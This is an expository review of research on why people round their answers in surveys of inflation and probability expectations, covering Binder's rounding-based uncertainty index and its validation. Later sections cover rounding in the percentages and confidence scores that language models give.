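The newer procedure also requires more evidence before it assigns a fine unit. Under the original rule, one answer of 35 was enough to give a person a unit of 5. The new rule requires either two such answers on the same topic or one on that topic and another at least as fine on a different topic. Giustinelli and colleagues would rather assign a unit that is too coarse than one that is too fine, because a range that is wider than necessary still contains the person's belief. If the unit is too fine, the belief may lie outside the range, and any conclusion drawn from the range may be wrong.

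They also corrected a mistake in the treatment of people who use only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The original rule classed these people as rounding to the nearest five because they gave answers of 25 and 75, so an answer of 50 stood for 47.5 to 52.5. When they are classed as rounding to the nearest 25, the same answer stands for 37.5 to 62.5, a range five times as wide.

Depending on the topic, 40% to 61% of respondents rounded more finely in the tails than in the center, and 3% to 7% rounded more coarsely in the tails. People with more education and higher scores on tests of memory and reasoning tended to round less, while those over 80 tended to round more.

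Pooling the rounds only makes sense if people keep their rounding habits over the years. Using 12 questions that appeared in every round, Giustinelli and colleagues found that 79% to 81% of people stayed in the same response pattern or moved to a neighboring one from one round to the next. About 70% would have done so between 2002 and 2004 even if the patterns in those two rounds had been unrelated, because most people are in two neighboring patterns, so the stability is less remarkable than they say. Better evidence is that 41% of people stayed in exactly the same pattern between those two rounds, compared with about 30% expected by chance. Rounding habits therefore persist to some extent, though many people change theirs.

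### One answer each from many people

Manski and Molinari's approach needs a long list of questions. The Michigan survey asks for only one number about inflation over the next year, so Binder needed another way to identify the people who round. She explains in the Mercatus Center's *Consumer Inflation Uncertainty Is Rising* that she wanted to use this survey because its records go back much further than those of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's newer survey, which asks for the probabilities of different inflation rates. Binder published her method in *Measuring uncertainty based on rounding* (2017), and the 2014 version gives the derivation in detail.

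She assumes that some people are fairly sure of their forecast and give it to the nearest whole number, while others are so unsure that they give the nearest multiple of five. An answer of 7% can therefore only come from the surer group, but an answer of 10% could come from either.

Researchers can use neighboring answers to estimate how many people rounded. Suppose that in one month 12 people say 10%, but very few say 9% or 11%. A smooth curve fitted to the answers that aren't multiples of five implies that only 2 people would have said 10% without rounding to a multiple of five, so the other 10 must be rounders. The researcher can't tell which 10 they are, so each of the 12 has a probability of 10/12, or about 0.83, of being a rounder.

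Binder does this for all answers at once with a mixture model, which treats the answers as a blend of two distributions. She assumes that forecasts in each group follow a bell curve before people round them. Let the surer group's curve have mean m and standard deviation s, and the unsure group's curve have mean M and standard deviation S. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, then the probability that someone in the surer group answers j is

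L(j) = Φ((j + 0.5 − m)/s) − Φ((j − 0.5 − m)/s)

for any whole number j. This is the area under the curve within half a point of j. For someone in the unsure group, the area extends 2.5 points in each direction:

H(j) = Φ((j + 2.5 − M)/S) − Φ((j − 2.5 − M)/S)

This formula applies when j is a multiple of five. For any other j, H(j) is zero. If λ is the share of unsure people among those who give a number, the probability of getting the answer j from a randomly chosen one of them is

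P(j) = λH(j) + (1 − λ)L(j)

The model has five unknowns: λ, m, s, M and S. To estimate them, Binder uses the likelihood, which is the probability that the model would produce exactly the answers observed that month. If N people answered and R₁ to R_N are their answers, the likelihood is

P(R₁) × P(R₂) × … × P(R_N)

She picks the five values that make this product as large as possible, and repeats the process for every month. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that someone who answered j belongs to the unsure group, which she calls ζ (zeta):

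ζ(j) = λH(j) / P(j)

In the example above, λH(10) corresponds to the 10 rounders and P(10) to all 12 people who said 10%. For an answer such as 7%, ζ is zero because H(7) is zero.

The same answer can have a different ζ in different months. In an invented month, λ is 0.34, the surer group's forecasts have a mean of 3% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and the unsure group's have a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone who answers 10% is almost certainly in the unsure group (ζ is above 0.99), because hardly anyone in the surer group expects inflation that high. For an answer of 5%, ζ is about 0.62. If the surer group's mean were 5% instead of 3%, more of its members would answer 5% without rounding to a multiple of five, and ζ would fall to about 0.50. In the real data, Binder found that an answer of 5% was less likely to come from an unsure person when inflation was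 close to 5%.

Between 1978 and 2013, the unsure group made up an average of 34% of the people who gave a number. Since 48% of answers were multiples of five, this implies that about 71% of the multiples of five came from unsure people. It also implies that about 21% of the surer group's answers were multiples of five, close to the 20% expected without heaping.

The model fits the answers much better than a single bell curve does, but this is a weak comparison because a single bell curve can't produce spikes at 5 and 10. The better fit confirms that many people round to multiples of five, but not that they round because they are unsure.

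A ζ of 0.83 means that a respondent has an 83% probability of belonging to the unsure group. The model doesn't include a measure of how unsure that group's members are. With some additional assumptions, Binder estimates that the variance of their predictive distributions is on average about four times that of the surer group, which makes their typical error about twice as large.

### The inflation uncertainty index

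In an average month, about 10.5% of respondents say they don't know what inflation will be. Binder sets ζ to 1 for these people, which means she counts them as definitely in the unsure group. She does the same for respondents who answer below −10% or above 25% (fewer than 1.5% of respondents), since they probably misunderstood the question.

Her inflation uncertainty index is the average ζ of everyone interviewed in a month. If D is the share of people who don't know, the index is

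U = (1 − D)λ + D

For example, U is 0.41 when D is 10.5% and λ is 34%. Binder has also published the index on a scale from 0 to 100, along with a version for inflation over the next five to ten years.

The estimated λ and the share of answers that are multiples of five have a correlation of 0.98, so a researcher could find nearly the same changes in uncertainty over time by counting round numbers. The model matters more for comparing individuals, because a simple count would treat an answer of 5% the same as an answer of 20%.

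The index tends to rise in recessions. It averaged 0.64 in the 1981–82 recession, fell as inflation came down, and reached its lowest value of 0.22 in May 1997, after months of low and steady inflation and unemployment. It peaked at 0.81 in February 2009, during the financial crisis.

The correlation between the uncertainty index and inflation was 0.75 from 1978 to 1996 and −0.25 from 1997 to 2013. Binder's explanation is that people become unsure when they expect the central bank to act but don't know how, which can happen when inflation is too low as well as when it is too high. Over the whole period, the index correlates more strongly with inflation's distance from the Federal Reserve's 2% target (0.57) than with inflation itself (0.44). The five-to-ten-year version of the index was about as high as the one-year version until the late 1980s and has been lower since.

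However, ζ varies much more between people than over time. The month of the interview accounts for only 6% of the variation.

| Group | Multiples of five | "Don't know" | Average ζ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 6% | 0.34 |
| Women | 46% | 15% | 0.48 |
| College graduates | 41% | 6% | 0.34 |
| People without a college degree | 45% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Highest third of incomes | 43% | 5% | 0.34 |
| Lowest third of incomes | 46% | 16% | 0.49 |
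| Aged 30–64 | 43% | 9% | 0.39 |
| Aged 65 or over | 43% | 19% | 0.49 |
| Largest stock market investors | 36% | 4% | 0.28 |
| People without such investments | 43% | 18% | 0.49 |

Much of the difference between groups comes from people who don't give a number. If people aged 65 or over said "don't know" as rarely as those aged 30 to 64, and the average ζ of the older people who gave a number stayed the same, the older group's ζ would fall from 0.49 to about 0.43, closing more than half of the gap between the two age groups. The figures therefore reflect "don't know" answers as well as rounding.

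### What the methods assume

Neither method works on a single round number from one person. Manski and Molinari need the person's other answers, and Binder needs answers from other people. Both methods also depend on assumptions about why and how people round. The ranges that Manski and Molinari assign are correct only if the following hold:

- **People keep to the same rounding unit.** The unit can differ between topics, and in the refined version between parts of the scale, but not between similar questions. If someone says 37% about a matter they have looked into and 40% about one they have hardly considered, the 37 can make the 40 look exact. The method can therefore identify people who round coarsely, but it isn't suited to finding the particular questions on which a person is unsure.
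- **People's finest answers reveal their unit.** This becomes more plausible the more questions they answer. Someone who could have been more precise but never was will get ranges that are too wide, which is the safer mistake.
- **The true belief lies within half a unit of the answer.** Some people may say 50% because they have no idea, in which case the right range is 0 to 100. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, objects that the method also limits every multiple of ten to a range of 10 points for people who use such numbers, though their beliefs may be much vaguer.

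Giustinelli and colleagues point out that the method also works when a person has a range of probabilities in mind rather than a single one, provided that range fits inside the range assigned to their answer. They would rather let such people give a range directly.

Binder's method doesn't need a consistent rounding habit, because it uses one answer per person, but it needs stronger assumptions about the population:

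- **There are two groups, and all their members follow the rule.** Everyone whose uncertainty is above a certain threshold gives a multiple of five, and everyone below it gives the nearest whole number. A very unsure person who says 7% gets a ζ of zero.
- **People round to multiples of five only because they are unsure.** People who round for other reasons, such as habit, look exactly like unsure people. The wording of the question may add to their number, since it begins "By about what percent".
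- **Without rounding, each group's forecasts would follow a bell curve.** If a news report leads many well-informed people to expect exactly 5%, the model will mistake some of them for rounders. Binder also tried a distribution with more extreme values, and her estimates changed little.
- **The threshold stays the same.** Binder doesn't need to know how much uncertainty it takes to make people round. But if that amount changes over the years or differs between groups, the index can change or differ when uncertainty does not.
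- **People who say "don't know" are very unsure.** Some may simply want to finish the interview.

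## Whether rounding in surveys tracks uncertainty

Binder's index estimates people's uncertainty from how they round, so it needs to be compared with the uncertainty they report when surveyed directly. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's survey, which began in 2013, allows this comparison because it asks each person to give probabilities to different ranges of inflation. The bank's researchers fit a smooth curve to those probabilities and measure the person's uncertainty by the curve's interquartile range, which is the width of its middle half.

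In her 2022 brief for the Mercatus Center, Binder compared the median interquartile range with her long-horizon rounding index and found a correlation of 0.85. The agreement is impressive because the two measures come from different people answering different questions, and because the index uses forecasts for five to ten years ahead while the New York figures refer to two to three years ahead. However, both series rise after 2020, which can produce a high correlation even if their smaller monthly movements have little in common.

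*Economic uncertainty and subjective inflation expectations* (Rossmann, 2019) rebuilds Binder's model for the Michigan survey, using 172,548 answers from people interviewed twice, six months apart, between 1978 and 2017. This version treats "don't know" as a third type of response and lets the chance of rounding vary from person to person. The resulting index is nearly the same as Binder's (correlation 0.96). It has a correlation of 0.78 with a measure of how unpredictable the economy is and 0.53 with a count of newspaper articles about economic uncertainty, but only 0.36 with inflation itself.

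Rossmann also found a correlation of 0.71 between people's tendency to round and their tendency to say "don't know". This fits Binder's decision to count both as signs of doubt, although people with little interest in the survey might also do both. In another version of the model, some people round to fives and others to tens. The index rose after the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers mainly because more people rounded to tens, and after Hurricane Katrina mainly because more people rounded to fives.

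These correlations describe whole populations and don't show whether the people who round are the ones who are unsure. If 20 people in 100 are unsure in a calm month and 40 in a turbulent one, and the same numbers round, the two series match perfectly. But the 40 who round in the turbulent month could be the same 40 who are unsure, or only 16 of them could be unsure, the number expected if rounding and uncertainty were unrelated among individuals.

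### Rounding and doubt in the same person

Several researchers have therefore compared each respondent's rounding with their uncertainty. Clements (2021), in *Rounding behaviour of professional macro-forecasters*, reports Binder's finding that respondents to the New York survey who gave wider distributions were also more likely to round their point estimates. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, found the same among 2,972 households surveyed by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, in July 2024. The standard deviation of a household's distribution averaged 1.64 percentage points. After adjusting for age, income, education and other characteristics, it was 0.92 points higher for households whose point estimate was a multiple of five.

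That is a large difference between groups, but rounding and those characteristics together explained only about 5% of the variation in uncertainty. Many people must have rounded despite giving narrow distributions, and many others must have given wide ones without rounding.

A laboratory experiment allows a closer comparison of the same person's forecasts at different times. In *Rounding Up*, McMahon, Petersen and Rholes (2026) analyzed 17,328 forecasts by 293 people, who predicted inflation in simulated economies and earned more for accurate predictions. After each forecast, participants gave a range around it. They earned something for the range only if it contained the actual inflation rate, and narrower ranges earned more. Inflation stayed near zero, so McMahon and colleagues counted a forecast as rounded if it was a multiple of 0.1 percentage points. About 48% of forecasts for the next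 period were rounded.

When someone's range was one standard deviation wider than usual for that person, the chance of a rounded forecast rose by about 5 percentage points. With so many forecasts, the effect is clear, but changes in a person's uncertainty explained less than 1% of the variation in rounding.

Because sessions were randomly assigned to economies, the experiment also shows that uncertainty can cause rounding. In their first run of 30 periods, participants in volatile economies rounded 10 percentage points more often than those in calm ones. In their second run, the difference was only 3 points and could have been due to chance. Sudden large shocks, however, increased rounding in both runs. In an earlier experiment by Ruud and colleagues, people also rounded more when a color-detection task was harder.

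The design also separates uncertainty from the difficulty of coming up with a number. Participants saw a point forecast from the simulated central bank, a distribution, both, or no forecast. The table shows how much more often each group rounded its next-period forecasts than people who saw only the point forecast. The last column gives the increase in the width of their ranges, in standard deviations.

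| What participants saw | Increase in rounding | Increase in reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 9 points | 0.24 |
| Point forecast and distribution | 5 points | 0.42 |
| Distribution only | 15 points | 0.83 |

People who saw both a point forecast and a distribution reported more uncertainty than people who saw nothing, but they rounded less, and their increase in rounding was not statistically significant. This is probably because the central bank had given them a precise number to start from. People who are unsure can therefore still give a precise answer if they have a precise figure at hand.

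### The reasons people give

Dovern and Glas also had the Bundesbank ask people why they had rounded. The Bundesbank asked everyone who had used at least one multiple of five when assigning probabilities to ranges of inflation. This included nearly all households, since 92% had used only multiples of five. The 2,174 people who answered chose one main reason from a list. The last column of the table compares the average standard deviation of each group's distributions with the average for all of them, in percentage points.

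| Main reason for rounding | Share | Difference in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The values were their actual expectations | 41.1% | −0.18 |
| To simplify the answer | 24.1% | +0.13 |
| Uncertain about the answer | 14.2% | +0.02 |
| To save time | 6.6% | −0.01 |
| Another reason | 4.1% | +0.19 |
| Unfamiliar with probability | 3.7% | +0.40 |
| Would have preferred not to answer | 3.6% | +0.24 |
| Unfamiliar with inflation | 2.6% | +0.30 |

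Only about one person in seven chose uncertainty, and their distributions were about as wide as everyone else's. After adjusting for personal characteristics, the estimated difference was 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the study rules out a large difference but not a small one. Rounding was also no more closely related to the width of the distributions among people who chose uncertainty than among the rest.

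This is evidence against the idea that people round to signal doubt, but it is weaker evidence against Binder's index than it first appears. The question was about rounded probabilities, whereas her index uses rounded point estimates, which were much rarer in this survey (11% of point estimates were multiples of five). "Uncertain about my answer" is also ambiguous. A person may be quite sure that inflation is hard to predict, and give a wide distribution without doubting how to fill in the form. Dovern and Glas add that people may not know why they rounded, or may defend a rough answer afterward by calling it their actual expectation.

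Some people were also interviewed the month before or after. About 90% of them had the same share of multiples of five in both months, but only about a fifth had exactly the same standard deviation. This kind of rounding seems to be a habit that changes little when uncertainty changes. However, most people already used only multiples of five, so their share could not rise.

### What practice does to round answers

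People round less as they get used to a survey. New respondents to the New York survey round to a multiple of five 45% of the time, compared with 30% after ten months, according to McMahon and colleagues, who used data from 2013 to 2025. New and experienced respondents answer in the same months, so changes in the outlook for inflation can't explain the difference. Kim and Binder found earlier that people also report less uncertainty after repeated interviews. Practice may make people surer about inflation, more comfortable with the questions, or both.

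This matters for average expectations because people who round give much higher numbers. In their first month, their forecasts are about 6.9 percentage points higher than non-rounders' forecasts. Since 45% of people round, the overall average is about 3.1 points above the non-rounders' average. By months 10 to 12, the gap between the two groups has shrunk by 3.8 points to about 3.0, and 30% of people round, so the overall average is only 0.9 points above the non-rounders' average. The overall average has therefore fallen by about 2.2 points, even though non-rounders' forecasts have hardly changed.

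McMahon and colleagues attribute most of this fall to a decline in the upward bias caused by rounding, but that claim is too strong. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, so it can't by itself produce a gap of 6.9 points. People who round must also hold higher expectations or choose their round number in some other way, such as picking the first one that seems large enough. If only the share of rounders had fallen and the gap had stayed at 6.9 points, the average would have dropped by about 1 point instead of 2.2.

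*Making sense of consumer inflation expectations* (Reiche and Meyler, 2022), a European Central Bank paper that extends Binder's approach to the euro area, has a similar problem. Since 2004, consumers there had put inflation over the previous year at 8.7% on average, when it was actually 1.5%. Reiche and Meyler suggest that uncertainty helps explain the gap, because unsure people round and rounding raises their answers. They find that rounders do report higher inflation, and that rounding is more common among women, younger people, those with less income or education, and those with a gloomy view of the economy. But someone who knew the true rate and rounded it to the nearest multiple of five would have answered zero, which is too low. The survey also has no separate measure of how sure people are, so the paper can't test its assumption that rounders are unsure.

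Round answers predict larger errors. In the New York survey, rounders' forecasts missed actual inflation by 6.3 points more than other people's. The difference was still 4.5 points after McMahon and colleagues adjusted for personal characteristics and reported uncertainty. Rounding therefore gives information about accuracy that reported uncertainty does not, at least in a group of households.

Practice is less of a problem for Binder's index than for comparisons between surveys. A third of the people in each month's Michigan sample are returning for a second interview, and the rest are new. Because this mix stays the same, practice affects the overall level of the index but shouldn't make it rise or fall over time.

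### Professional forecasters

Professional economic forecasters round their point estimates much less. Clements studied 127 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1981 and 2019. Between 17% and 19% of their inflation and unemployment forecasts were multiples of half a percentage point, close to the 20% expected if everyone gave one decimal place with no preference for halves. Forecasters who rounded more often didn't report wider distributions, although Clements had to measure uncertainty with distributions for related variables instead of the same ones.

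About 85% of the probabilities the professionals gave for the economy shrinking in the current quarter were multiples of five, and those who rounded more tended to be less accurate. They may have worked out a good probability and then simplified it for the survey. To test this, Clements estimated from past surveys what probability usually went with a given growth forecast, then used each person's own growth forecast to calculate an unrounded probability. For the current quarter, the calculated probabilities were more accurate than the stated ones for 27 of 36 forecasters, and more than 10% better for 16 of them.

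Rounding could not have caused such a large loss. Clements simulated forecasters who made full use of their information and then rounded, for example to the nearest ten percentage points 40% of the time. Their scores got worse by less than half a percent. He concludes that the professionals' forecasts did not make full use of the available information even before they were rounded. Rounding was more likely a sign of weaker forecasters than the cause of their errors.

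One of his results does support the uncertainty explanation. When he fitted a version of Binder's two-group model to the probabilities, the rounding group's distribution was wider. But he had too few answers to estimate the model separately for each survey, so he couldn't check whether rounding increased when uncertainty did.

Among professional forecasters, rounding can even accompany lower reported uncertainty. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, examined distributions for inflation, growth and unemployment from the US survey and its European Central Bank counterpart. In 74% to 79% of them, most of the probabilities were multiples of five. Forecasters who rounded spread their probability over about four ranges on average, while the others generally used about eight. The rounders' variances were about half as large as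 those of the other forecasters.

For forecasts a year or more ahead, the rounders' squared errors exceeded their stated variances by a wider margin than the other forecasters' did, a sign that their narrow distributions reflected overprecision rather than better knowledge. Glas and Hartmann suspect that the rounders rely on judgment and the others on formal models. In a special survey by the European Central Bank in 2008, 79% of forecasters said their probabilities came from judgment, about the same as the share who rounded. The bank doesn't publish the individual replies, so nobody outside it can check whether the forecasters who relied on judgment were also the ones who rounded.

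Rounding itself explains little of the difference in variance. When Glas and Hartmann rounded the unrounded distributions to multiples of five, the variances fell by only 7% to 11%. They therefore use rounding to identify distributions that are probably too narrow, and correct the average by relying on the unrounded ones. The correction raises measured uncertainty in both the United States and the euro area.

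The uncorrected average can also change even if nobody becomes more or less certain. In the European survey, the share of unrounded distributions grew from about 5–15% in the early years to 30–45% in recent ones. Suppose the variance stays at 1 for rounders and 2 for everyone else. If the unrounded share grows from 10% to 40%, the average variance rises by 27%, from 1.1 to 1.4.

The form of the question also affects these distributions. In 2014, the US survey cut the width of its inflation ranges roughly in half. Forecasters who kept the same beliefs should have used about twice as many ranges, but the average number used rose only from four to five, so measured uncertainty fell. Most checks on household rounding compare it with distributions of this kind, so an imperfect match may be partly due to the distributions.

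### From a group to a single answer

If the share of round answers rises in a household survey that keeps the same question and the same mix of new and returning respondents, uncertainty has probably risen. Comparisons between groups are riskier. In the New York survey, 52% of people with no more than a high school education gave multiples of five, compared with 27% of college graduates. Greater uncertainty may explain some of that gap, but so may how hard people find the task or how they usually talk about numbers. Comparing households with professionals makes even less sense, because rounding goes with wider distributions among households and narrower ones among professionals.

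A single round answer is weak evidence that the respondent was uncertain. In Rossmann's model, someone who says 5% has only a 54% chance of having rounded to a multiple of five, and even those who rounded may not have done so out of doubt. The figure for an answer of zero is 57%, but it is hard to interpret. The Michigan survey records a zero when people say that prices won't go up, so many of them never chose a round number.

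In the laboratory results, rounding is a weak signal of uncertainty that can be useful for a group but is nearly useless for one person. Suppose someone is one standard deviation more unsure than usual half of the time and one standard deviation less unsure the other half. At the rates in the experiment, they would round about 53% of the time when unsure and 44% when sure. Seeing one round forecast would raise the probability that they are in the unsure state from 50% to about 55%. But with 1,000 independent forecasts from each state, the nine-point difference would be about four times its standard error, and a researcher would be very unlikely to miss it.

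## Rounding in the numbers that language models give

Language models round percentages about as heavily as people do. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models act as financial advisers to 1,000 invented clients. Each prompt described a client, including their age, income, savings, debts and attitude to risk. The model then divided the client's money among 20 investment products, in percentages that had to add up to 100. The prompts contained no instruction to use round figures, but between 89% and 100% of the percentages were multiples of five, depending on the model.

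Ross and Lo measure this tendency with an index. If p is the share of answers that are multiples of five, the index is

b = (p − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20)

About one whole number in five is a multiple of five, so b is 0 when multiples of five are as common as chance would make them, and 1 when every answer is a multiple of five. Suppose a model rounds half of its answers to multiples of five and the rest are spread evenly across the whole numbers. A fifth of the unrounded answers will also be multiples of five, so p is 0.6 and b is 0.5. When unrounded answers are spread evenly, b estimates the share of answers that the model has rounded to multiples of five.

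The index b ranged from 0.87 to 1.00 for the four models. It is only 0.35 for the inflation forecasts in the Michigan survey, where 48% of answers are multiples of five. But it is about 0.96 or more for the older Americans who stated the percent chance of events such as living to 75, because hardly any of them gave numbers between multiples of five. A high index is therefore normal for some kinds of percentage and doesn't distinguish models from people.

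Because the percentages must add up to 100, a portfolio can't contain just one share that isn't a multiple of five. The shares in a portfolio are therefore not independent choices, and the 1,000 portfolios contain less evidence about rounding than the same number of independent percentages would.

### Advice and estimates

Ross and Lo point out that reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio for a given client. A recommended share therefore has no true value, unlike an estimate of a fact, so nobody can check whether rounder recommendations are less accurate. A round recommendation also doesn't necessarily mean that the adviser lacks information. An adviser who knew everything about a client might still recommend 25% in bonds, because 24% would make no noticeable difference and 25% is easier to remember.

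One result does look like an effect of knowledge. In a second round, the models had to search the web for current interest rates, recent market performance and economic conditions before giving advice. The share of multiples of five fell from 89–97% to 63–69% in the three GPT-5.4 models, but only from 100% to 96% in the older GPT-4o.

Better-informed advisers might round less, but the search also filled the prompt with precise figures, such as interest rates with decimals, none of which was the right share of bonds for a client. In the laboratory experiment by McMahon and colleagues, people who saw a precise forecast rounded less than people who saw none, even though they reported more uncertainty. The GPT-5.4 models may likewise have copied the precision of the numbers they found.

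Searching also led all four models to spread the money more widely. An adviser who wants to put 3% into gold can't use only multiples of 5%, so wider spreading could reduce rounding by itself. However, GPT-4o's portfolios spread out the most and its rounding changed the least, so this can't explain the difference between the models. A likelier reason is that GPT-4o made little use of what it found. When two other models compared the written explanations, they preferred GPT-4o's search version for its grounding in market conditions only 10% of the time, compared with 100% for the full GPT-5.4. This makes it plausible that the search results caused the fall in rounding, but it doesn't suggest that they did so by reducing uncertainty.

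### Confidence scores

Models also round numbers meant to express how sure they are. Developers often ask a model to write a certainty score next to its answer, and researchers call this score verbalized confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) collected these scores from six models on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common scores made up 78% to 92% of the scores it gave. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values.

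| Model | Most common score (share of answers) | Correct when giving it | Multiples of five on a 0–100 scale | On 0–73 | On 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 94% | 77% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 79% | 97% | 82% | 65% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 79% | 89% | 71% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 76% | 90% | 75% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 83% | 92% | 78% | 63% |
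| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 71% | 95% | 83% | 68% |

How often the models round isn't consistently related to how accurate they are. GPT-5.2 answered the most questions correctly (81%) and Qwen3-30B the fewest (68%), but they rounded almost equally often. Llama 4 Maverick rounded the least, and its accuracy was in between. Rounding and accuracy aren't consistently related across the three sets of questions either. All six models were less accurate in mathematics than in general knowledge, and their scores bunched more tightly in mathematics. But they were least accurate on the misconceptions, where their scores bunched less than in mathematics.

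Dai and Wang then changed the scale from 0–100 to 0–20. The scores became more varied, even though a model that rounded to multiples of five could have given equivalent scores on the new scale, with 19 replacing 95, for example. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-5.2's scores went from being about as varied as 3 equally common values to about as varied as 7. For every model, the 0–20 scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy shrank by 2 to 4 percentage points, although Dai and Wang warn that this gap is an unstable measure when scores bunch together. The models could evidently make finer distinctions than their scores on the 0–100 scale showed.

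Even on the short scale, 61% of GPT-5.2's general knowledge scores were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20, though these are 24% of the available values. These scores correspond to confidence levels of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, which are much further apart than the steps of five on the long scale. The model seems to favor numerals that look round, regardless of the confidence level they represent.

The odd ranges in the table are a stricter check. On a scale from 0 to 73, the popular confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 100% become 66, 69 and 73, none of which is a multiple of five. If a model converted one of these levels to the new scale, it would rarely give a round number. Yet between 71% and 83% of the scores were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, 58% to 68% were multiples of five, and between 9% and 21% of the scores fell clearly outside the permitted range. People might also round on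 such a scale and say 70 out of 73, but the result does rule out the idea that the rounded scores are a simple readout of confidence.

### Where the preference comes from

The preference for round scores doesn't come from the decoding rule. Dai and Wang collected most scores at a temperature of zero, but when they raised it to 1, 88% of GPT-5.2's scores on the general knowledge questions were still multiples of five. They also looked at the token probabilities of two models with public weights, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. Just before the model wrote its score, multiples of five had 92% and 94% of the probability on the long scale, and 67% and 70% on the short one. These probabilities closely matched how often the models wrote round scores (correlations of 0.93 and 0.91), as expected, since the decoding rule picks the score from them.

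Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because such numbers are common in the training text, but they did not count numbers in any training text. Frequency is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that models avoid multiples of five and ten when asked to pick a number. They do this only after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. If frequency alone determined the choice, tuned models would prefer round numbers in this task too.

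It seems more likely that models have learned which numbers suit which request. Marks and confidence scores are usually multiples of five, while a random number is expected to look random. In *CBEval* (2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100, and its grades clustered at multiples of five.

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measures a model's tendency to favor certain numbers by asking it for random numbers in many different wordings and averaging the probabilities. A researcher who used this as a baseline for correcting estimates could correct for the wrong tendency, because asking for a random number may itself discourage round answers. The paper allows for such differences between tasks by also testing prompts that begin with the instructions for the real task.

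### Telling models not to round

Developers might ask models for numbers that are less round. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, which gave probabilities for 100 events, such as a company declaring bankruptcy by the end of the year. One prompt included an instruction to make sure that predictions "do not unnecessarily favour round numbers".

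The forecasts became slightly less accurate. The Brier score was 0.011 worse than with the plain prompt in the main analysis and 0.007 worse in a simpler comparison. Both differences could easily have been due to chance.

The experiment was also far too small to detect the expected benefit. If the models had been rounding to the nearest ten percentage points, and the instruction had restored every lost digit, the score should have improved by about 0.0008. The standard error of the simpler comparison, which used 389 forecasts, was about 0.0047, nearly six times as large. Reducing the standard error to half the expected benefit would take around 50,000 forecasts.

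The accuracy scores don't show whether the forecasts became less round. The instruction may have led the models to pick different numbers instead of stating the same ones more precisely. The average forecast rose from 45.3% to 47.9%, but rounding to the nearest ten moves some forecasts up and others down, so undoing it should leave the average almost unchanged.

### Models as survey respondents

Some researchers use models in place of survey respondents, which seems to allow a direct comparison between how models and households round. They usually describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) did this at the Bank of England with GPT-3.5, whose training text ended in September 2021. They gave it the age, income, region and other characteristics of real respondents to the Bank's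 survey from late 2022 and early 2023, along with the latest price rises for food, energy and other goods.

These answers can't show whether the model rounds to 5% or 10%, because it had to choose from bands such as "risen by 13–14%". Someone who thinks prices have risen by 10% has to pick the band just below or just above.

In the study's November 2022 sample, the standard deviation of people's answers was about 4.8 percentage points, while the model's was 3.8 at a temperature of zero and 5.6 at a temperature of 1.5. The spread of a simulated survey therefore depends on temperature, which has nothing to do with inflation or with anyone's information about it. Even when the overall spread was similar, the simulated individuals weren't realistic. The correlation between people's answers and the answers the model gave in their place was never above 0.05 in that sample.

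Language models' open-ended answers can cluster far more tightly than people's. *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (Towards Data Science, 2026) describes *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?*, a study its author carried out with Ami Dalloul of the University of Duisburg-Essen. A version of Meta's Llama 3 imitated respondents to the New York Fed's survey in 2020. The median answer of about 3% was right, but 92% of the simulated people gave exactly the same number, and none was more than 3 percentage points away from it. Among the real respondents, 44% were more than 3 points from the most common answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models gave similarly narrow ranges of answers.

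Llama's answers heap on a single number near 3%, not on multiples of five as household survey answers do. If 92% of its answers are that number, at most 8% can be multiples of five. Binder's method assumes that every unsure person gives a multiple of five, so it would classify almost nobody in the simulated population as unsure. The more likely explanation, which the article also favors, is that the model had memorized official inflation figures and published survey results, and repeated them regardless of which person it was imitating.

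The researchers then trained Llama to forget those statistics. With one method, the share of identical answers fell from 92% to 24%, and 43% of answers were now more than 3 points from the most common one, almost as many as among real people. This procedure could help in studying rounding because it changes the information a model has without changing the question. However, the training also used individual answers from real surveys to preserve the model's general abilities. If a retrained model rounded more, it might have picked up the habit from those answers rather than rounding because it had lost information.

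### One model is not a population

Even if a model's answers did cluster on multiples of five, the survey methods would not apply to them. Binder's method divides a population into surer and less sure people, but when one model answers the same question 1,000 times, the decoding rule draws every answer from the same distribution. If 400 of the answers are 10% and the rest are other whole numbers, the variation comes from these random draws and doesn't show that the model was unsure on some occasions and sure on others.

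The method does not work at a temperature of zero, where the answers are all the same. If all 1,000 answers are 3%, the estimated share of unsure respondents is zero, because 3 is not a multiple of five. If they are all 5%, the estimate could be anything from zero to one, because the answers fit equally well whether everyone rounded to the nearest whole number or everyone rounded to the nearest multiple of five.

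Binder also counts people who say "don't know" as very unsure. Anesti and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to choose one option, and at a temperature of zero it always did. At a temperature of 1.5, some answers were missing or invalid, as many as 102 for the question about inflation five years ahead. Counting these as doubt would make the model look less sure at higher temperatures.

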